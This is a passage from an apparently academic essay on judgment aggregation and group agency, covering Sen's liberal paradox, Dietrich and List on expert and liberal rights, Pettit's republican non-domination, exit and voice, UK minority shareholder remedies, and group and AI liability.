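The theorem assumes neither independence nor completeness, so giving up one of them, which resolves conflicts between majorities, doesn't help here. The theorem also applies to the court, whose agenda is connected, though too loosely to force a dictatorship. Suppose one judge has the final say on whether there was a contract and another on whether the defendant broke it. If the first sees a contract but no breach, the second sees a breach but no contract, and the third agrees with either of them, the court must find both a contract and a breach, yet also find the defendant not liable because all three judges do.

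### Rights for subgroups, and vetoes

The result also holds when the rights belong to two subgroups that share no members, like the two halves of the expert committee. Dietrich and List need only assume that a subgroup settles its question when all its members agree. A right to settle the question by majority vote would be stronger, so the result would still hold.

Subgroups can come into conflict even if they overlap. Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, imagines a company choosing among three candidates. The first has sales experience and technical expertise, the second has sales experience and communication skills, and the third has technical expertise and communication skills. Each pair of departments may jointly insist on one qualification:

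- Human resources and sales may insist on sales experience.
- Human resources and research may insist on technical expertise.
- Sales and research may insist on communication skills.

Suppose human resources votes for the first candidate, sales for the second and research for the third. Each pair of departments then agrees on its qualification, so the company must hire someone who has all three qualifications, but no candidate does.

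Kretz gives a test for whether a set of rights can cause this. Some sets of features can't occur together, though any smaller selection of them could. The rights are safe if, for every such set, the groups with rights to those features have at least one member in common. That member can't consistently vote for all the features, so the groups can never exercise all their rights together. The company could pass the test by letting only the whole committee insist on communication skills, since human resources would then belong to every group with a right. Kretz also treats unanimity as a right of the whole group, so the test covers Lewd and Prude, whose rights fail it because nobody belongs to all three of the groups "Lewd", "Prude" and "both of them".

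If a group must answer every question, a veto can work as a final say. Lewd can make the group answer "yes" by blocking "no". Dietrich and List's theorem therefore still holds for such a group when two members have only vetoes over a proposition and its negation. If the group may leave questions open, vetoes cause no contradiction. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto over everything, but it can lead to stalemate.

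Vetoes can also work without stalemate if they can block only one outcome and the other is the default. For example, when the court is an oligarchy of all its judges, any of them can block a finding against the defendant. Such a veto protects only those who benefit from the default. It would protect a worker from a pay cut, but a worker in danger of electrocution needs the company to act, and a veto can't make it do so.

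### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen's original 1970 result concerns rankings instead of yes-or-no judgments. In that version there is only one copy of the book, so at most one person can read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Lewd has the right to decide between Lewd reading and no one reading, so society ranks Lewd reading above no one reading. Prude has the right to decide between Prude reading and no one reading, so society ranks no one reading above Prude reading. Both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so society must also rank Prude reading above Lewd reading, which makes its ranking circular.

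Dietrich and List derive Sen's theorem from their own by treating each comparison, such as "it is better that Lewd reads than that no one does", as a proposition. Any two such comparisons are conditionally dependent, because further comparisons can always link them in a cycle. The agenda is therefore connected, so no rule can give two people a right over even one comparison each while respecting unanimous preferences.

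Sen's requirement assumes that some pairs of options differ only in a matter personal to one individual, such as the colour of that person's wallpaper. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) points out that the requirement would be odd elsewhere. If it applied to state surveillance, at least two individuals would be dictators over some part of the programme. Many decisions that companies and states make are like surveillance, in that no option affects only one member.

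Some theorists object that Sen misdescribes rights. They think a right to read a book is the ability to choose whether to read it, and has nothing to do with how society ranks the results. Kretz illustrates the difference with two neighbours who can paint their houses white or yellow. Ann wants her house to differ from Bob's, and Bob wants his to match Ann's. If each controls society's ranking of any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own house, the ranking forms a cycle even without a unanimity principle, a result known as Gibbard's paradox. If each simply chooses a colour for their own house, no contradiction arises.

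For a group agent, this suggests leaving protected matters out of the group's judgments. That removes the contradiction, but the members can still end up with an outcome they all like less than another. If Lewd and Prude each use their rights over the single copy, Prude declines it and Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

### Designing around the conflict

Dietrich and List describe three situations in which rights and unanimity are compatible. In the most dependable one, no proposition under one member's control is conditionally dependent on a proposition under another's. They compare this to people living on separate Robinson Crusoe islands and think it is rare in real collective decisions.

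A designer could reduce conflicts between members' rights by keeping questions that link those rights off the agenda. If society never has to decide whether Prude should read the book if Lewd does, their two rights don't interfere. But rights are hard to keep separate. Two departments can each control their own spending until everyone agrees to cap the total. Emulations that shared a computer would have the same problem if each could decide how much processing time to use. Since a group's past decisions constrain its later ones, rights that were separate at first may become linked over time.

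Another way to avoid the conflict is for at least one member to adopt the others' judgments on the matters they control. Dietrich and List call such a member deferring in the case of expert rights and empathetic in the case of liberal rights. If the experts on the link accepted their colleagues' view that emissions are high, they would expect warming, and the committee would no longer be unanimous against it. In the proof, the group adopts the deferring member's judgments on everything. These judgments are consistent, agree with every other member on the matters that member controls, and include whatever everyone accepts. But this rule gives the deferring member complete control over any matter that nobody has a right to.

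People often defer to experts, and a committee can encourage this by having each specialist explain their evidence before the vote. It is harder to get people to empathize with each other about private matters. The operator of a group of AI representatives might train one of them to defer to the others, but it would then misreport its user's views whenever the user disagreed with the others.

It is also enough for one member to hold no position that the others could contradict by exercising their rights. Dietrich and List call this being agnostic about expert matters and tolerant about private ones. A tolerant Lewd would have no view on whether Prude reads. Because Lewd intends to read, he would also have to give up the view that Prude should read if Lewd does. Limiting the ballot to whether Prude reads and whether Lewd reads, with each answering only for themselves, would have the same effect,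 but it would also prevent members from raising reasonable concerns about one another's choices.

These two remedies depend on members' attitudes, and Dietrich and List warn that there is no guarantee anyone will have the right ones. Timing may help in some cases, though not in the version with one copy. In the version with two copies, Prude wants to read the book if Lewd does, so if Prude could wait until Lewd had started, Prude would choose to read it and the conflict would disappear.

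The conflict would remain if members reported probabilities instead. Suppose the emissions experts put the chance that emissions are above the threshold at 90 per cent, and the chance that they are above it without causing warming at 80 per cent. The experts on the link put these chances at 10 per cent and zero. Both groups can then consistently put the chance of warming at 10 per cent. If the committee takes each figure from the half that knows most about it, it must put the chance of high emissions at 90 per cent and the chance of high emissions without warming at zero. It must then put the chance of warming at 90 per cent or more, even if every member puts it at 10. Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, shows that the liberal paradox holds in general for rules that combine probabilities. As before, a group can avoid the paradox by excluding combinations of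 opinions in which rights might conflict, or by avoiding agendas on which every issue is connected to every other.

### Spheres of control in *Group Agency*

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit require a well-designed group to reach sound judgments, give members suitable incentives, and secure members' control. *Leviathans Welcome!*, Paskalev's (2011) review of the book, explains that the last requirement, the "control desideratum", concerns members' rights and freedoms within the group. Each member alone should have full control over some propositions on the agenda. This would also reduce domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, because the group would have no power over those propositions.

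List and Pettit accept that a group can't always meet this requirement while staying rational and preserving unanimous judgments. They relax the conditions and conclude that even a group as powerful as a state can leave its members certain spheres of control. They suggest, among other things, giving the group a suitable culture and structure, and making its actions accountable and non-arbitrary.

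Paskalev calls this the least satisfying part of the book. One objection is that the idea of a protected sphere gives little guidance in hard cases, such as the dispute over Danish newspaper cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. The other is that accountability gives members some control over what the group does, not a sphere that belongs to one member alone. The second objection is strong, because a worker who can demand reasons for a decision about their private life has less protection than one whose company can't make the decision. The first objection matters more for designing rules, because someone has to decide which propositions belong to which member. If the operator of a group of AI representatives draws up that list, it can leave out whatever it wants to control.

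Paskalev also asks why the group's sphere should prevail if nobody can draw the boundary clearly. The answer may be obvious for a state, but List and Pettit's theory recognises many other group agents. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* reports that List and Pettit think groups should have more limited rights than individuals, which favours the members here.

### Whether rights or unanimity should give way

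A group that can't avoid the conflict has to limit either its members' rights or the rule that unanimous preferences prevail. Sen argued for keeping the rights and sometimes overruling a unanimous preference. Dietrich and List explain that one can defend this by looking at why people agree. Lewd and Prude both want Prude to have the single copy, but this is partly because Prude wants to control what Lewd reads and Lewd wants to see Prude read something offensive. Economists call such preferences meddlesome, and a group might reasonably give them little weight.

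The case for respecting unanimity is that overruling it seems to protect nobody. If both readers would rather Prude had the book, enforcing their rights gives them a result they both consider worse. One compromise makes rights alienable, so that they lapse when they conflict with other rights or with a unanimous judgment. Another, which Dietrich and List take from Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, gives each right its own threshold, so that some rights are harder to override than others.

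If rights lapse, the group still has to decide whose rights lapse. In the example with two copies, it can satisfy the unanimous wish either by stopping Lewd from reading or by making Prude read. A voluntary deal over the single copy would also be unstable. After agreeing to read it, Prude would prefer to put it down, and Lewd would then pick it up. To make the deal hold, the group would need the power to force Prude to read.

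The choice of method for expert rights depends mainly on which is more often correct. Suppose a committee has one expert on emissions and one on the link, and they disagree as in the table. Suppose also that each premise had an even chance of being true beforehand, that the experts err independently, and that there will be warming only if both premises are true.

| Expert's accuracy on own question | Expert's accuracy on the other question | Chance of warming, though both reject it |
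|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% | 37% |

In the top row, the committee should trust the expert rights and overrule its unanimous judgment, because each expert rejects warming based on an opinion about the question they know less about. In the other rows, unanimity is the better guide, because the experts' advantage on their own questions is too small to make it probable that both of their positive findings are true.

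Some members have the final say without anyone granting it. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* considers a group planning how to reach a goal when only one agent can carry out a certain action, so only that agent can judge whether the action is feasible. The same paradox arises, and according to the course, it is unclear how a group should handle such agendas in general. Taking away that agent's say wouldn't help, because if the agent can't perform the action, voting that it is feasible won't change that.

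Whether liberal rights should give way to a unanimous vote depends on how freely members vote. If only unanimity can override a right, the group can't override Prude's right unless Prude votes for the proposition that overrides it. A member who understands the consequences and can safely vote no therefore loses little under this rule, although Prude might have to vote insincerely to keep the right. But a member who depends on the group for wages, or an emulation that depended on it for processing time, might not dare to vote no. Unanimity among AI representatives would also mean little if it came from a shared model, since their users might disagree. The case for rights that hold even against a unanimous vote is stronger in such groups.

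## Exit, refusal and contestation by members

A right to vote no is little help to a member who is afraid to use it. Members who were outvoted, or who had no vote, may still be able to leave the group, refuse to carry out its decision, or contest the decision until the group changes it.

### Endorsing a group without voting

Pettit thinks that members can endorse what a group does without voting for it, if they have the power to leave or to contest, everyone knows they have it, and they don't use it. Every group has to rely on this kind of endorsement for at least some of its procedures. If members had to vote on each procedure before using it, they would need a procedure for that vote, then a vote on that procedure, and so on without end.

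If silence can count as endorsement, very few members need to vote on anything. Pettit accepts that a small committee, or even one officer, may decide nearly everything while the other members take no part and need only be kept content. Most large organisations work like this. But silence is evidence of endorsement only to the extent that members have the power to object or leave. A shareholder who keeps shares they could easily sell shows some satisfaction with the company, but staying in a job shows very little if resigning would mean losing a home.

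### Who decides whether to act for the group

Pettit leaves it to members whether to act in a group's name. If a company has decided to close a factory and needs the signature of an executive who thinks it should stay open, the executive decides whether to sign. Pettit gives two main reasons for putting the person first. People mostly control whether they join and leave groups, and others treat them as the same individuals throughout. Colleagues ask the executive to do what the company needs, and thank the executive afterwards. Pettit also thinks it makes no sense to picture the person and the company as two parties arguing inside one head. Two people whose reasons are tied to their own careers or loyalties may run out of arguments and have to compete or toss a coin, which a person and a company can't do inside the same head.

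The philosopher Carol Rovane rejects this priority. She argues that in the usual examples of group agency, the group has the same kind of agency as an individual (Rovane 2019). On her view, an agent exists wherever someone works out what to do by weighing a set of considerations together, whether those considerations are spread over one human life, part of one, or several.

A philosophy department must set the requirements for its doctorate, and one professor would abolish all of them except the dissertation. But in the meeting she helps work out what follows from everything her colleagues have raised, including the case for a language examination that she would drop at once if the decision were hers. For Pettit, she is lending her mind to the department and can take it back. Rovane holds that this thinking belongs to the department, and that the professor's own point of view is what remains.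 Being human doesn't automatically make her a single agent to whom both belong.

Pettit's view makes refusal the basic safeguard, since the group can do nothing that its members won't do for it. Rovane's view implies that refusal may not stop the group. A scientist who resigns from a weapons project keeps a clear conscience, but the project can hire someone else and carry on, so outsiders need ways to hold the project itself to account. That criticism is sound even for someone who doubts that a department can own part of a professor's thinking. But it doesn't show that members should give up the power to refuse, and Rovane's view makes it harder to say who would use that power, because the department, not the professor, would decide whether the professor's contribution continued.

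Refusal works better for members who are hard to replace. An organization can quickly replace one clerk among hundreds, but the only engineer who can restart a power station has something close to a veto.

### Freedom as non-domination

Members who can refuse or leave without much loss have less to fear if the group's goodwill ends. Dependence on another's goodwill is a central concern of republicanism, a tradition in political thought that goes back to the defenders of the Roman Republic. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Republicans say he is still dominated, and therefore unfree, because he has no control over the master's power to interfere.

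Pettit (2019) applies this to the state in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. Pettit calls a state legitimate if the way it exercises power over its citizens is morally justified. Good results alone can't justify it, because a benevolent dictator might produce them. The rulers' virtue alone can't justify it either, because even virtuous people can become corrupt or have a weak moment, and the citizens' liberties would depend on that not happening.

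Removing every tyrannical official wouldn't be enough either. A judge who must impose a sentence or lose their post has no real choice, so the judge doesn't dominate the prisoner, but the state still may. If Pettit is right, a group can dominate its members even when nobody in it does, and members who watch only their managers will miss this.

Pettit also considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that it could keep up with changes in technology and in what people want. Even if it could, someone would have to decide whether to install it and whether to keep it. If no one revisited that decision, later generations would live under the will of whoever introduced the robot. The first objection may weaken as software improves, but the second doesn't depend on how good the robot is. The second would apply equally to a standing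 body of AI representatives, although Pettit was writing about states.

### Influence and control

Control would remove the domination, and control requires more than influence. A worker whose angry letter makes the managers more stubborn has influenced them, but not in the way the worker wanted. For Pettit, a person controls a power only if it operates on terms that the person has imposed.

Interference doesn't dominate a person when it follows that person's own instructions. Suppose you keep taking expensive weekend trips on impulse, so you give a friend your passport and tell them not to return it without a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and the friend refuses. The friend has stopped you from travelling, but only as you instructed.

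The state differs from the friend in several ways, and Pettit tries to deal with each.

- You never set the state up. Pettit replies that history left the world divided into states, and no one's will imposes that fact on you now.
- The state has power over millions of others too. You therefore can't expect more control over it than they have, since that would give you power over them.
- Citizens will never all agree on the terms. Pettit settles for terms that come from a system of influence open equally to everyone, and that everyone who accepts living as an equal could support.

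This last step replaces each person's own control with a share in collective control. The political theorist Anna Stilz objects that Pettit confuses protecting the citizens as a body with protecting each of them. Pettit answers that an equal share is all that any individual could fairly demand. That explains why no one should have more, but it doesn't prove that an equal share is enough, since someone with one vote in 50 million has very little power to impose terms on anybody.

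Pettit therefore adds a test of whether the shared control is strong enough. If a zoning decision cuts the value of your house, you should be able to regard it as bad luck, like a storm, and have no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will. This requires that officials have to defend their decisions by considerations that count for everyone, and lose if they can't. A council might pass if it rezoned your street because it needed the land for a hospital, but it would fail if it did so because your neighbours had voted for the other party.

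Elections alone won't secure this, so Pettit also recommends that independent bodies draw electoral boundaries and publish economic data, that auditors check those bodies, and that people be able to challenge all of them in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Pettit (2024) says that citizens can exercise control actively or keep it on standby. A lecture handout hosted by Colorado State University (2025) adds that contestation depends on freedom of information, exchange and association. Critics complain that spreading power this way creates too many veto points and leads to gridlock, though Pettit thinks the complaint is mistaken.

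In return, citizens of a legitimate state who object to a law should contest it within the system. They may campaign, sue, or openly break the law and accept the punishment, but they shouldn't try to overthrow the regime. Pettit thinks this duty weakens as the state becomes less legitimate. The theory therefore gives members a reason for restraint only where they already have effective ways to object.

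### Whether the people become the new master

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that republican freedom is impossible. If the people are too weak to resist the state, it dominates everyone. If they are strong enough to resist it together, they can presumably also act together against any one person, and so they dominate each individual.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do so together. All three are now kind. Simpson says the slave is still unfree, because he needs their joint permission to do what he wants and has good reason to flatter them. If kindness doesn't free a slave with one master, it shouldn't free a slave with three. The same would be true of a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well after all the villagers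 have sincerely given up caste prejudice. They could still change their minds and attack him, and only their own consciences prevent it.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who could form a team don't yet have a team's powers. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. Two neighbours who want to attack her can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to and both can see how to do it, such as when and where to meet. Raising the subject with a neighbour is risky in a decent society, so the two will probably never find each other, and therefore they don't dominate her.

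The people as a whole can meet these conditions when they resist a government. If it cancels an election, citizens may all know that the first protesters will have wide support, and they know where to gather. That shared knowledge gives them power over the government, but not over a random jogger. Lovett and Pettit admit that this knowledge may be missing where the government intimidates people or citizens have stopped caring. They also accept that some groups do dominate. For example, white customers in a segregated town have power over a Black customer when each knows that the rest would help throw that customer out, whether or not they use that power.

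Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the point with a simple game. Two people can stop a third from doing something only if both act. Suppose each of the two gains 5 if the third person is stopped and loses 1 by acting.

| | Other acts | Other doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| You act | You gain 4 | You lose 1 |
| You don't act | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two will act if they expect the other to act, and otherwise will do nothing, even if the prize rises from 5 to 5,000. Ingham and Lovett say that a pair who expect each other to do nothing lack the power to interfere, however much they both want to.

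This answers Simpson's claim that domination is everywhere, but I doubt it works for the slave with three kind masters, because three people who know one another well could quickly form a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might reasonably fear them, but say he fears only that they will acquire the power to interfere. That distinction is little comfort to a slave who has to flatter all three.

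The argument also applies to the members of a group agent. Ten thousand employees may all want to stop a company's decision and still be powerless, for the same reason that the would-be attackers are. Their protection depends on whether they can learn one another's views and agree on a plan without the company punishing whoever speaks first. None of these authors were writing about software, but AI representatives could exchange views in seconds, which might make them much better than people at both resisting a group and ganging up on one member.

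### When leaving is a real option

A member who can leave doesn't need to organise other members for protection. Ingham and Lovett give the example of an employer who threatens to fire a worker for dressing the wrong way. In a perfectly competitive labour market, the threat would be empty because the worker could take an equally good job elsewhere. In actual markets, finding another job takes time and money, and there may be few employers nearby. Ingham and Lovett suggest public provision for basic needs, which limits how much a worker can lose, and stronger bargaining rights, which make the threat of a strike more credible.

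Leaving a state is harder still. Pettit points out that permission to leave one country is no use without permission to enter another, and no country has to grant it. Open borders everywhere wouldn't solve the problem if every state dominated its members, because people could then choose only which state dominated them. The same could happen in an industry whose firms all treated their workers alike.

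Joining a group freely does not protect members who can no longer leave it. Pettit recalls that in Rome a foreigner might sell himself into slavery to live there. He consented to becoming a slave, but had no say in what followed. Someone who hands permanent authority to an AI representative would be making a milder version of the same bargain.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") affect each other. Easy exit can weaken voice. When Nigerian businesses became dissatisfied with the state railway, those that cared most about good service moved their goods to lorries. These businesses were also the most likely to complain, but the railway could rely on public money, so losing them put little pressure on it to improve. The remaining customers got worse service than they would have if those businesses had been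 unable to leave.

Being able to leave can also strengthen members' voice, because managers pay more attention to someone who might go. Hirschman thought this works best when members are loyal enough to try complaining before they leave. Loyalty gives complaints time to work, although it can also keep people hoping for reform long after they should have left. Voice can also support exit, by warning others about the group or by winning better terms for those who leave.

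The relationship between exit and protest can change within one country. For decades, East Germany lost possible opponents as dissatisfied people left for the West. Hirschman later argued that in 1989 exit and protest began to work together, as the sight of so many people leaving brought others onto the streets to demand change.

The right to leave a group agent is a more reliable protection for members who leave than for those who stay. It protects those who stay most when the group needs the members who might leave, and when those members say why they are leaving.

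### Minority shareholders in UK company law

Company law combines exit and voice, and courts apply it every year. A minority shareholder can lose every vote and, in a private company, may find no buyer for their shares. The UK's Companies Act 2006 protects such shareholders in several ways. Suppose Ann holds 60 per cent of the votes in a small company, Ben 26 per cent and Cal 14 per cent.

#### Special resolutions

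Some changes, such as altering the articles (the company's internal rules), need a special resolution, which requires at least 75 per cent of the votes. If Ann and Cal vote to change the articles, they have 74 per cent between them, so Ben can stop them by voting no, without starting any proceedings. Cal alone can't stop Ann and Ben, who have enough votes between them.

The requirement does not cover most of what a company does. An ordinary majority can remove a director, so Ann can control the board, which normally decides on contracts and salaries. Ben can block changes to the rules, but Ann's directors can still use the existing ones to pay her generously.

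Special resolutions can also override the result of the group's own procedure. Under the standard articles for private companies, shareholders can pass one to tell the directors to do something or not to do it. Pettit's three workers could use this power to cancel the pay sacrifice that they all oppose, even though voting on the reasons had produced it. The company would then have to revise its view of one of the reasons or hold contradictory views.

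#### Class rights

A company can issue different classes of shares, and might give Cal's class the right to appoint a director. If the articles have no procedure for changing that right, Ann and Ben need the consent of three quarters of the class to change it. Cal owns the whole class, so he has a veto. When several people share a class and most of them agree to a change, those who didn't agree can ask a court to cancel it if they hold at least 15 per cent of the class. They have 21 days to apply, and must show that the change would unfairly prejudice the class.

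This protects the wording of a right better than its value. In *Greenhalgh v Arderne Cinemas* (1946), a company split another class of shares into smaller ones with one vote each, which sharply reduced Greenhalgh's share of the votes. The Court of Appeal held that his rights hadn't changed, since each of his shares still carried one vote.

#### Derivative claims

If Ann, as a director, sells the company's land to her brother at half price, the company has a claim against her, but it is unlikely to sue because she controls it. Any shareholder, however small their holding, can ask a court for permission to bring the claim on the company's behalf. This is called a derivative claim, and it covers negligence, default, breach of duty and breach of trust by directors.

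The court must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success wouldn't pursue the case, or if the shareholders have properly authorised or ratified what happened. Ratification can't depend on the votes of Ann or people connected with her. The greater weakness is that any money goes to the company, so Cal takes on the lawsuit mainly for the benefit of the other shareholders, including Ann, the defendant. If he recovers £100,000, his stake gains about £14,000 in value and hers about £60,000.

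#### Unfair-prejudice petitions

A shareholder can also petition a court on the ground that the company has been run in a way that unfairly harms the interests of some or all of the members, including the petitioner. Cal might do so if Ann paid herself all the profits as salary and never declared a dividend. The court can make whatever order it thinks fit, including forbidding an act, regulating the company's future conduct, or requiring Ann to buy Cal's shares at a fair price.

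A buyout gives Cal the exit he couldn't find in the market, but he loses his say in the company, and Ann keeps it. He also has to prove unfairness. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999), the House of Lords held that a shareholder may not demand a buyout simply because trust has broken down. Litigation can take years and cost more than a small stake is worth.

These remedies depend on more basic rights. Shareholders can inspect the register of members, and those with 5 per cent of the votes can require the directors to call a general meeting. Both rights make it easier to meet the conditions that Lovett and Pettit describe, because shareholders can find out who might join them and have a meeting at which to act. Employees who own no shares can pay a fee to inspect the register, but they can't require a meeting or bring a derivative claim or an unfair-prejudice petition. An AI representative couldn't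 take those three steps either, because it isn't a legal person and can't own shares, but the person it represents could.

### Whether the protections benefit shareholders

Research on whether such laws work has mostly compared countries. In *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (2002), Rafael La Porta and colleagues studied 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies and found that investors valued firms more highly where the law protected minority shareholders better, as one would expect if the law prevented controlling owners from taking the firm's wealth for themselves. But countries with strong shareholder laws also differ in many other ways, and measuring the laws proved difficult. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), Holger Spamann rechecked the most widely used index of shareholder rights and corrected the scores of 33 of its 46 countries.

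The price buyers will pay for control is a more direct measure. If a controlling owner can take benefits that other shareholders don't get, a controlling block should sell for more per share than the market price. *Private Benefits of Control* (Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales, 2004) examined 393 such sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14 per cent of the firm's equity on average, with national averages from −4 to 65 per cent. It was worth less where minority shareholders had better legal protection. But when Dyck and Zingales considered several explanations together, pressure from newspapers and strict tax enforcement seemed to matter more than shareholder law. Tax inspectors who look for hidden profits may therefore also protect Cal.

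Studies that follow countries over time give weaker support. *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development* (John Armour and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that strengthening shareholder protection affected stock market growth in the long run. *Ownership: Evolution and Regulation* (Julian Franks, Colin Mayer and Stefano Rossi, 2009) reports that British companies acquired large numbers of outside shareholders in the early twentieth century, when the law gave minorities little protection. It suggests that these shareholders relied heavily on informal trust. Neither result shows that legal protection is useless to a shareholder in Cal's position, since a law can rescue people from unfair treatment without enlarging the stock market.

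People also rarely use some of these rights. Armour, Black, Cheffins and Nolan (2009), in *Private Enforcement of Corporate Law*, searched for lawsuits filed between 2004 and 2006, before the 2006 Act's rules on derivative claims came into force, that accused directors of British public companies of breaching their duties. They found almost none. An unused right may still deter misconduct, as Pettit's idea of standby control would suggest, but it may equally be too expensive to use, and we can't tell which from the number of lawsuits.

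The evidence suggests that minority shareholders do better where controlling owners find it hard to take money secretly, and legal rights are one of several things that make it hard. Most of the studies concern large listed companies, whose shareholders can usually sell. They are weaker evidence about small private companies, where a minority shareholder is more likely to be unable to sell and has more need of a court.

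### What each safeguard requires of a member

All these protections depend on members having abilities that software members might lack. The legal rows describe UK company law.

| Safeguard | Powers it assumes a member has | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to act for the group | Can stop and think before acting, and survive the penalty for refusing | The group finds a replacement |
| Leaving | Can go, take enough along to live on, and join or form something better | The alternatives are equally bad |
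| Threatening to leave | Can make the threat believable, and contributes something the group would miss | The group is glad to lose a critic |
| Contesting a decision | Can learn what the group did, speak safely, and reach someone with the power to change it | Officials listen and change nothing |
| Resisting together | Can find out what other members want and agree on a plan with them | Each member waits for the others |
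| Special resolution | Holds more than a quarter of the votes cast, alone or with allies | Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority |
| Class rights | Belongs to a class with rights of its own, and can withhold consent or go to court in time | The right survives but loses its value |
| Derivative claim | Can obtain evidence against a director and persuade a court to allow the case | The company receives the money |
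| Unfair-prejudice petition | Can prove unfairness and pay for a lawsuit | The usual remedy is a buyout, which ends membership |

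## Who is responsible when the group harms a member

If none of these safeguards protects a member, that member may still want someone to answer for the harm. In the pay-sacrifice case, suppose Worker C was right that the loss of pay would be unbearable, and C falls behind on the rent. All three owners opposed the sacrifice, so C can't name anyone who chose it.

C might blame A and B, who both wrongly judged that the members could bear the loss. But neither wanted the sacrifice, and C helped bring it about by voting that the danger was serious and that the measure would work. Any of the three could have stopped it by changing one honest vote. If responsibility belongs to whoever could have stopped it, C is as responsible as the others.

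In a larger group, the same rule may leave nobody responsible. List (2019) points out in *Group Responsibility* that when a majority wins by more than a vote or two, no single voter could have changed the result. A looser test counts as a contributor anyone whose vote was a necessary part of some set of votes big enough to win. If 67 of 100 workers judge the loss bearable, any 51 of them would be enough, and each of the 67 belongs to some such set, so all 67 contributed. A worker who contributed to a harm doesn't necessarily deserve blame for it, though, and one who studied the evidence and answered honestly has a good excuse.

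### When a group can bear responsibility

On a definition that List adapts from Johannes Himmelreich, there is a responsibility gap when something with only minimal agency does an act, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same would have been responsible. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

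It is tempting to close the gap by blaming the company. List warns that the gap alone doesn't justify this, because some harms are nobody's fault. If a freak combination of foot traffic causes a stampede in a town centre, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, it would be absurd to blame "the pedestrians" as a body. A group must first meet three conditions:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on those judgments.
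- Information: it has what it needs to make those judgments, or could reasonably get it.
- Control: it can choose between alternatives, and what it does depends on its own beliefs and goals, not on a fluke.

Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets out similar conditions and holds that businesses, universities and churches routinely meet them. List thinks whether an organisation meets them depends on how it is set up. Many firms have compliance departments and ethics committees, which let them make moral judgments as firms. The workers' company may fail the first condition, because its members vote on danger, effectiveness and cost but never on whether the result would be fair to C. It would have a better claim to moral agency if any worker could put that question on the agenda and the answer could stop the sacrifice.

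List would require powerful organisations to show that they meet the conditions before being licensed to operate in high-stakes settings. Under this rule, the ferry company should not have been allowed to run ferries if it did not meet them.

Pettit argues that a group that meets the conditions can be to blame for more than its members are, because members may have excuses that the group lacks. Suppose one department of a firm knows that a door sometimes fails to close, and another knows that nobody checks it before departure. Each department can say it didn't know what the other knew, but the firm had both facts and no procedure for combining them.

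### Where the blame and the penalties go

List argues that group responsibility comes on top of individual responsibility, so blaming the group does not excuse someone who designed a bad procedure. People can be responsible for enacting the group's decisions (as managers do), for authorising them (as directors and shareholders do), or for designing the organisation. C could therefore hold the company responsible for the sacrifice and also blame whoever chose premise voting without providing any way to reverse a result that nobody wanted.

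In practice, a court or an angry public may stop once it has found one culprit. A stricter approach is to give specific people a legal duty to find and repair dangerous procedures, and to hold them personally responsible if they don't. It would also remove the excuse that no member supported the group's decision. Judges whose court reaches a verdict none of them supports still agreed to sit on the court and follow its procedure, and they could have resigned. Holding them responsible seems fair, because they know the procedure well and have real alternatives. It is less fair for C, who may have had to accept the company's rules to get a job.

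Penalties raise a harder problem, because a company can pay only with what would otherwise go to its owners, employees or customers. If a court fines the workers' company £30,000, each of the three equal owners loses £10,000, including C, whom the company had already harmed. If the company pays the £30,000 to C instead, C still bears a third of the cost and gains only £20,000. To fully compensate C for a £30,000 loss, the company would have to pay £45,000. A derivative claim would help C even less, since the company would receive the money.

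Critics of corporate punishment argue that it is either unnecessary or unfair. If the people who bear the penalty deserve it, the law could punish them directly without blaming the group. If they don't deserve it, punishing the group is unfair to them. This is a strong objection to fines meant to express blame, but a weaker one to compensation, because owners who share a firm's profits can reasonably share the cost of its mistakes even if they did nothing wrong. Compensation is also usually more useful to a harmed member than punishment.

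Holding a group responsible also doesn't require giving it rights against the people it has harmed. List would grant a group rights, such as the right to own property, only where this serves people or other beings that matter for their own sake.

### Accepting liability for AI

List extends the licensing rule to autonomous AI. Society should permit such systems in high-stakes settings only if they meet the same three conditions, or if a legal representative takes full responsibility for what they do. Assets or insurance would have to cover any fines and compensation. The aim is to stop people from escaping liability by delegating a risky decision and then saying "the algorithm did it".

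The second option is easier to put into practice. Under strict liability, which already applies in the food industry, an owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if they weren't careless. List also reports a reviewer's suggestion based on vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. A court would ask only whether the system had acted unreasonably while serving its owner's purposes, so it wouldn't need to settle whether the system was a moral agent. List also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which, like a flight recorder, would record a system's internal state to help investigators find out what happened.

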